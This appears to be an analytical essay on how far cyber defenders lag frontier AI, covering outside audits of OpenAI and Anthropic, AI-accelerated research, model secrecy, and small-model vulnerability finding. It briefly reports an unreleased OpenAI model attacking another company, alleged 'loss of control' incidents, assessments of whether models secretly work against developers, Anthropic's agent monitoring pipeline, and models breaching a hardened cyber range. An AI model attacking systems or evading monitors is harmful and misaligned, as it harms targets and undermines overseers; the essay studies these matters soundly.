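|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by reward | Not stated | Covers only that run |
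| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying a model's internal workings | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can study unreleased models and talk to the people who made them. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it assesses. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI also promised Apollo and Transluce the computing power and tools to run their own tests, though this doesn't necessarily include a model as strong as the ones they are testing.

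The assessors still have much less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

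OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce, including broader access, in early 2027. So far it has brought in evaluators as promised, but has not given them the access that Altman promised. If Apollo started when the agreement was signed, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. A model that OpenAI's staff began to use in November could be out of date by then.

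The deepest outside study of Anthropic so far was separate from the pledge. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents over time, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR wrote a roughly 100-page report. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could say only that material was missing and whether a finding depended on it.

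Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since the danger METR was studying would grow if more companies sped up. But the redactions mean that everyone else has to trust the judgement of the handful of people at METR who have seen the evidence.

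### What the public can see

Most people judge AI by the models they can use. When METR's study of Anthropic came out on 5 November, the company had at least three models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and reports that they finished training between July and October.

Seeing only released models can mislead observers about how fast AI is improving. The system card for Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The difference is small and well within METR's margin of error. But thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models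 could reasonably conclude that Mythos had been a single jump and that the usual pace had then resumed. That explanation doesn't fit the data once unreleased models are included.

Even when the public can use the same model as the developer's staff, the staff usually have more computing power and fewer safeguards, so outsiders may underestimate what the model can do.

System cards provide some of this missing information. From the Mythos Preview card, people could learn about a model they could not use, including when staff had begun using it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described the model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to debug the training of new Codex releases. Such statements show that companies use these systems internally, but not how many people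 use them or how much the systems do without supervision.

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the card cannot inform the public during the months of internal use before release. They normally don't publish one for a model that is never released. Companies also choose what to include in their system cards.

Some companies also publish risk reports, which are less closely tied to releases but hard to check. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, but METR (2026) judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. METR later compared the public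 version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly publish a few facts about their internal models, including scores on benchmarks related to AI research, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They acknowledge that a company might speed up its own research after learning that a rival had moved a large share of its computing power to internal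 use, but they think high-level summaries would mostly avoid this. The public would then know that a stronger model existed, but people still couldn't try it on problems they understand.

The public often learns about internal models because something has gone wrong. Few people would have known in July that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of attacking another company if the model had not done so. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but the lawsuit may reveal records that were not in any system card.

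## Does AI-accelerated research at one developer widen the lag?

METR's autumn study of Anthropic found that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. When progress speeds up, a defender who waits just as long for each new model falls further behind in capability. How much further depends on where the defender's tools come from. A defender who rents models from the accelerating company eventually benefits from its faster research, but one who relies on a slower rival may not.

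### The same delay at a faster pace

If capability grows at a steady rate r, a defender with a lag L has a capability gap of r × L. At 15 ECI points a year, a three-month lag is a gap of 3.75 points.

Suppose that AI takes over part of the research and the developer's rate jumps to m × r, where m is the progress multiplier. The newest internal models immediately start improving faster, but the defender keeps receiving models from before the jump until L has passed, so the gap grows at (m − 1) × r. Once the first models from the faster period reach the defender, both sides improve at the same speed again and the gap settles at m × r × L, while the delay in months is the same as before the jump.

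| Progress multiplier | Gap for a three-month lag | Equivalent lag at the old pace | Ratio of task lengths | Lag that would keep the gap at 3.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 ECI points | 3 months | 1.7 | 3 months |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 6 months | 2.8 | 6½ weeks |
| 4 | 15 points | 1 year | 8 | About 3 weeks |
| 10 | 37.5 points | 2½ years | About 180 | 9 days |

The task-length column starts from a time horizon that doubles every four months and assumes that the doubling speeds up by the same factor as everything else. The bottom row is an extreme case, but some forecasters take it seriously. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 20% chance that such an explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

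If progress keeps accelerating, the capability gap keeps growing even when the lag in time stays fixed. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every year. The gap for a defender who is always three months behind then doubles every year too, because three months contain twice as much progress as they did a year earlier. Buck and Anders similarly think that once progress becomes very fast, having information that is two months out of date could make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant.

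Faster progress also enlarges vetted defenders' head start over criminals. Project Glasswing's partners led the public by nine weeks, which equals about 2.6 points at 15 points a year and would equal 5.2 at twice that pace. Acceleration therefore helps these partners against criminals who wait for public models, but it also leaves them further behind the frontier system.

### Defenders who rely on a slower developer

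Many defenders run open-weight models or buy from a company that is not the leader. Suppose their supplier still improves at the old rate r while the leader moves at m × r. After a time t, the gap is:

r × L + (m − 1) × r × t

The gap grows without limit as long as the difference in speed lasts. With a three-month lag and a multiplier of two, it grows by 15 points a year, to 18.75 points after one year and 33.75 after two. The delay also grows, by half a month for every month after the first three, so after a year the defender is seven and a half months behind instead of three.

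The difference in speed lasts only if the leader's progress doesn't reach others. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with less computing power can compete by inventing better methods than the leader's, reproducing the leader's methods, or training on the output of the leader's models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking the leader, but the other two mainly help a follower catch up, which would be enough for most defenders. If followers pick up nine-tenths of the leader's extra speed, the gap at a multiplier of two grows by 1.5 points a year instead of 15.

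*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that when most discoveries are public, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is almost as hard as stretching it to thirty years. This assumes that everyone can use the discoveries behind the speed-up, but when one company automates its research, more of those discoveries come from inside the company. Suppose a company produces 30% of the ideas it uses and gets the rest from outside. If AI makes its own research five times as productive, its overall pace rises by a factor of 2.2 (0.3 × 5 + 0.7), and its own ideas make up 68% of the total. Competitors can then learn much less of what it knows from published work.

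Some of those ideas would still reach competitors through departing employees, theft or the models themselves. In a short online post, Whitfill, an economist at METR, doubts that self-improving AI would secure the leader's position. Amodei has argued that it could do so for the United States over China. One reply to Whitfill was that the leader would use its best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones. OpenAI, which claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on its models' output, already hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on that too.

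Stealing a frontier model could give a criminal or a rival state the most capable AI within a day, and better AI may make such theft easier. A hospital that obeys the law would not benefit unless the thief published the model.

A follower also needs enough computing power to use what it copies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. They illustrate this with an extreme case:

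C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not raise C until T grows. A small open-weight developer in that position could read all of the leader's research and hardly improve its models. The leader would face the same limit if its automated researchers produced new methods faster than it could build data centres.

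Past technological leads have usually worn away. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report by the research institute RAND, points out that Britain lost its industrial lead to imitators despite efforts to stop them. In the full report, RAND models how AI might break this pattern. A country with better AI would earn money by using it widely in its economy and spend that money on still better AI, until followers could no longer catch up. Defenders who depend on the followers' AI would remain behind too.

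### Which delays can AI shorten?

To keep the gap constant, a defender has to cut the total lag from L to L/m. Adoption delay may account for half of that lag, and AI can shorten only part of that delay.

The technical work is the easiest part to speed up. AI can connect a new model to a security team's logs, rewrite tests that the old model used, and check whether a patch breaks other software. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar change among OpenAI's own researchers. Several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

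Budget approval, contracts and questions of legal responsibility move only as fast as the people who handle them. By Amdahl's law, when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't soon determine how long the whole takes. At Anthropic, for example, the people who review code have become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

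A defender might lag the frontier by nine months: three waiting for release, two on technical work and four on approvals. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the lag falls to 7.2 months. But if the frontier also advances twice as fast, the capability gap still grows from 11.25 ECI points to 18. To keep the gap at 11.25 points, the defender would have to cut the total lag to 4.5 months, but waiting for release and getting approvals already take seven.

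Overseers inside a company don't have to wait for a model's release, but they can also run short of human attention. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, to people. If the number of agents doubled, Anthropic could double its automated checks by buying more computing power, but its staff would have to read twice as many cases or leave more of them to automated review.

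Some delays exist for good reason, such as when a regulator consults the people a rule will affect or a court hears both sides. A regulator with an excellent AI assistant could therefore read a company's report in minutes and still need months to act on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such institutions to fall behind if AI progress accelerates sharply, and they think rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which those elites could use to capture the institutions. Buck and Anders worry that the public might have its say only after companies have made irreversible decisions.

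### Why a clear leader might release less

The calculations so far assume that the accelerating company releases its models as promptly as before. If its pace doubles and longer release delays increase a defender's total lag from three months to six, the gap quadruples, from 3.75 ECI points to 15.

Buck and Anders think the lag could widen if a company's AI sped up its own research so much that competition no longer pushed the company to release models quickly. Its public products could then fall further and further behind the models its staff use for research. They also expect companies to sell more finished applications, which have higher profit margins and reveal less about the underlying model.

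AI researchers disagree about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 clearly addressed this question. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves.

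The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Limited computing power, which a company can use for its own research or to serve customers, came up in ten. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. Another expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained on its output, in which case the release lag for the large model would never end.

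Interviewees who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. Companies' need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews, and a startup founder argued that researchers underestimate how expensive it is to hold a model back. In seven interviews, researchers thought a government might intervene to stop a company from keeping such a model to itself.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons on each side than of how likely each side is to be right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

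Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop that would discourage secrecy. More capable models earn more money, which buys more computing power, which makes the next models more capable. A company that stops selling its best models loses part of that income, unless investors will pay for the research instead. This incentive to release a model is weaker if using it internally is worth more than selling it.

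*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4, and focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent. At 15 ECI points a year, its initial lead would be worth 3.75 to 11.25 points. If its research then ran four times as fast and its rivals' research did not speed up, it would gain another 45 points a year on them. The scenario shows how a modest lead could grow under these conditions, but it is not evidence that they will arise, since Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the size of the lead themselves.

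In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic paused releases, citing safety. These delays aren't clear evidence of a leader protecting its position, but a company doing so could give the same reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

### How much is AI speeding up research?

AI now does a large part of the work at the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research and development, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More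 than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, which doesn't by itself show faster progress. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking its results.

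OpenAI's figures are similar. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, and its median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures do, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power is limited.

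#### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's researchers estimated in an informal survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd doubts this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, partly because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt puts the true gain at about 1.6 times. Since progress also depends on computing power, Todd calculates that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

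These two numbers imply that each doubling of researchers' productivity speeds up progress by about 31%, if the effect is the same for every doubling. A fourfold gain in productivity would then multiply the pace of progress by 1.7, and a sixfold gain would double it. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold gain. The estimates differ because nobody knows how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

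That shortage matters because AI research consists largely of running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Ten times as many automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu also quote Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" as AI helps to make smarter AI. He is more likely to be right if labour can replace experiments.

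Evidence about how well AI can do research is also thin. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and METR found that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with them.

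Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares research decisions made by AI models with those made by human researchers. As Cunningham and colleagues report it, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next, which is one of the most likely bottlenecks in automated research.

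#### The jump at Mythos Preview

If AI is speeding up research, capability should be rising faster than before. Mythos Preview first looked like a sign of this. Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed about six months' worth of progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put the model roughly on the existing trend.

Todd suggests that the two indexes may contain different tests, with more programming and independent work in Anthropic's. A commenter on his post offers a simpler explanation, that both results come from Anthropic's data and the second chart only converts the scores so that readers can compare them with other companies' models. If so, the results agree, because Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, but an ordinary step for the industry as a whole.

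Todd thought the most likely causes were chance and an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. It was nearly six points above Anthropic's old trend line, but the next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it. Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on whether the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and estimates that vary this much cannot establish a new trend.

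The later estimates from Anthropic (1.7 times the earlier pace) and METR (1.9 times) make it less likely that one outlier model explains the acceleration. Neither estimate establishes a sustained doubling of the pace, though METR's margin of error includes a doubling.

Neither figure is a progress multiplier, because both compare two periods and Anthropic could have gained some of its speed from more staff and computing power. But AI was already helping a little before October 2025, so a comparison with research done entirely without AI might give a higher number. A multiplier between 1.2 and 1.9 is a reasonable guess. For a defender with a three-month lag, a multiplier of 1.2 would widen the gap from 3.75 ECI points to 4.5, as much as 18 more days of lag would have at the old pace. A multiplier of 1.9 would widen it to about 7.1 points, equivalent to nearly three more months.

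#### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, more productive research yields better algorithms, and better algorithms yield better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if one trip round this loop returns more improvement than went in:

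(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

From past data, they estimate the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much more productive researchers have become. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If researchers became four times as productive over the same period, each point added about 9% to their productivity. To meet the 15% condition, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

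The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the estimates it lists go up to a tenfold increase. Changing only that figure to tenfold would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the paper's estimate of 9%. But the 9% relies on the fourfold productivity gain, which the paper says is very likely too high. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 would reduce the estimate to about 3%, well short of either threshold. Research effort has probably also grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. For instance, OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents a hundredfold in six months.

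A single lasting increase in the leader's pace is enough to widen the gap for defenders, even below the threshold. If the leader crossed the threshold, the gap would keep growing even for a defender who rents every model from the leader after the same short delay.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to produce *growth spurts*, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.8. Even if it became free, the total would only halve.

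A temporary speedup by the leader would affect the two kinds of defender differently. Suppose the leader doubles its pace for six months and then returns to normal. For a defender who rents the leader's models with a three-month lag, the gap rises to 7.5 points, then falls back to 3.75 within three months of the speedup ending. A defender whose supplier never sped up ends up 11.25 points behind and stays there until the supplier catches up.

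The acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. A computer can also check whether a hack worked, so defenders' lag could widen most in finding and exploiting software flaws, and least in tasks that depend on human judgement.

Experts disagree about how much AI will accelerate AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that at a July 2025 workshop, some participants thought automated research could bring a dramatic acceleration and extreme risks, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among a group with strong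 forecasting records.

#### Is one developer pulling away?

Public results show little sign that one company is pulling ahead of the others, as it should be if automated research benefited only that company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Anthropic had also recently trailed on the ECI, so no company had held a secure lead there.

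These ratings cover only released models and predate Mythos Preview. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI now does much of their research, so a defender who rents from either probably has a supplier that benefits from the acceleration.

Defenders who use open-weight models are more exposed. On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. But the estimates for 2026 still put open-weight models roughly three to six months behind public closed ones on general tests. If closed developers had doubled their pace and open ones had not, that delay would be growing by about half a month every month, and the estimates show nothing like that. This may be partly because open developers can train on the output of closed models.

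## When is an older or weaker model good enough for defence?

A defender can be six months behind the frontier system and lose nothing if last year's models could already do the job. This is true of many defensive jobs, including sorting alerts and checking whether a known flaw is present. Defenders also have advantages over attackers that are unrelated to AI, and if these are large enough, a lag of several months may do little harm.

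### Advantages other than the model

A security team can read its own source code, network plans and logs, while an outsider has to steal or guess them. Companies told CyberScoop that models get replaced but always need data and context, which often only the organisation can supply. But attackers can also read open-source code, and keeping code closed protects it less than it used to. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed programs and write exploits for them.

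Defenders also have authority over their systems. A company can disconnect a server, cancel every password or press a supplier to fix its product, and an intruder can do none of this openly.

Some defences work whatever flaw the attacker has found. For example, nobody can attack a service directly from the internet if it has no internet connection. The Open Source Security Foundation similarly argues in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that old principles, such as giving each user and program as few permissions as possible, still work, and that AI mainly changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes.

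Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave similar advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He told organisations to remove unnecessary internet access, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. None of these steps needs a frontier model, and Haigh acknowledged that they are not new. He also wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours, which is far beyond the ability of a hospital that takes more than a year to install a fix.

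Repairs also last, so if a maintainer uses an ordinary model to fix a flaw in January, a much better model cannot exploit that flaw in June. But defenders can only repair the flaws they find, and new code introduces more.

In many projects, finding flaws is no longer the slow part. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that its AI-assisted initiative has reported to open-source projects. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes await a decision. In April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found using Mythos Preview were still unpatched. A newer model that found twice as many flaws would mostly add to these backlogs, so maintainers would gain more from help with repairs. However, an attacker with the newer model needs only one serious unpatched flaw.

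Finally, defenders can make up for a weaker model by running it more often. They have time to search before an attack, and small models are cheap. One open-weight model in a test by the security company AISLE cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 per million for text sent to Mythos Preview. For the price of having Mythos Preview read a file once, a defender could have the small model read it more than 200 times. Repeated readings help only if the model has some chance of spotting the flaw each time.

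### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

In the November review by ENISA and CERT-EU, maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed that about 84 of them (95%) were real. This is valuable because every false report takes time away from repairing real flaws.

The rate does not measure how many real flaws the models missed, which is where a newer model would be most likely to do better. OpenAI says the review used frontier models, including its own through Daybreak, and its Codex security plug-in. It gives no separate results for each model, so the review shows what skilled people can do with recent AI but not whether an older model would have been enough.

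Much of the accuracy may come from the people using the model. When CERT Polska looked for flaws in MikroTik's router software, its researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real systems and confirmed their impact before the vendor acted. A team like that can use a model that is often wrong, because the researchers filter out the mistakes. In July, ENISA (2026) had already pointed to existing models used by skilled security experts, and to open-weight models, which it expected to reach a level similar to the frontier within 9 to 12 months.

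### Can small models find what Mythos Preview found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several old flaws the model had found. AISLE gave the relevant pieces of code to much smaller models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models in one test recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of its main results.

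The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which involves subtle arithmetic, and on a patched version of the FreeBSD code. Six of the models took all three tests.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | A- | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | B- | 3 of 3 |
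| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | C | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | D | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | F | 1 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw and proposed nearly the same repair as the developers', while Qwen3 32B declared the code secure. But GPT-OSS-120b failed an easy exercise involving safe code that looks vulnerable. Four of the other models in the table passed that exercise, including the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b, while many larger commercial models failed it. A model's size and age are therefore poor guides to how well it will do a narrow task, and defenders do better to try several models on their own work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions a second study in which small open models reproduced much of what Anthropic had shown.

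Critics object that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasts searching a haystack for a needle with telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. A commenter on that essay cites an experiment by the company Semgrep in which even leading models missed the flaws when they searched without hints. Fort concedes that his tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own.

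False alarms are a bigger problem in an open search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed. A tool that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the sound ones produces about 110 reports, and one in eleven is real. The six models in the table gave false alarms on the repaired code in 12 of 18 attempts. At that rate, the tool would produce about 6,670 reports, and one in 667 would be real. The rate on ordinary code is probably far lower, because AISLE's test used code that closely resembled a real flaw. But even a few false alarms per hundred functions can overwhelm a volunteer. Fort says curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying people for finding bugs because of worthless reports.

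AISLE's work on live software is better evidence for older models than its test on selected code. Since mid-2025, months before Mythos Preview, its system has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. These include all 12 fixed in one security release. Outside parties have confirmed more than 180 of the system's findings across over 30 projects. The company used models from several developers and found that none was best at everything. Fort's later *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares AISLE with Anthropic using public security advisories. It also cites a University of California scoreboard that ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories.

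Fort is promoting his company's product, and the record does not show that AISLE would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Still, his results are compatible with Semgrep's. An older model may find little when it searches a large program alone, but it may find more as part of a good system that narrows the search, runs the model many times and discards false alarms. Expert teams can therefore make up for some of the lag. A rural hospital cannot build such a system but may be able to buy one.

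Writing an exploit was harder for the small models. None of them proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used to fit its FreeBSD attack into limited space. Several suggested other methods, which AISLE did not test. A maintainer who only wants to repair the flaw can usually do so without a working exploit, so in this case Mythos Preview's clearest advantage matters more to attackers than to defenders.

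### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence against relying on an older model comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network in which people or AI models practise attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the protected part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company, never did.

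Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, a security company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it has separate areas for office work, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started on an attacking computer, had no passwords, and had to gain control of the research area's Windows systems.

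In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, and NCSC specialists who reviewed the design found no complete route either, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
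|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With so few runs, the true success rates could be well below 100%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding in 11 out of 11 runs.

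The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company in several ways:

- No person or AI was watching for the intrusion or responding to it.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken in.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
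- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

The router mistake most limits what the test can show about attackers, because the runs give little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version. The lack of responders matters nearly as much, because the median run lasted at least 15 hours, which could give a security team time to notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks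 on their own.

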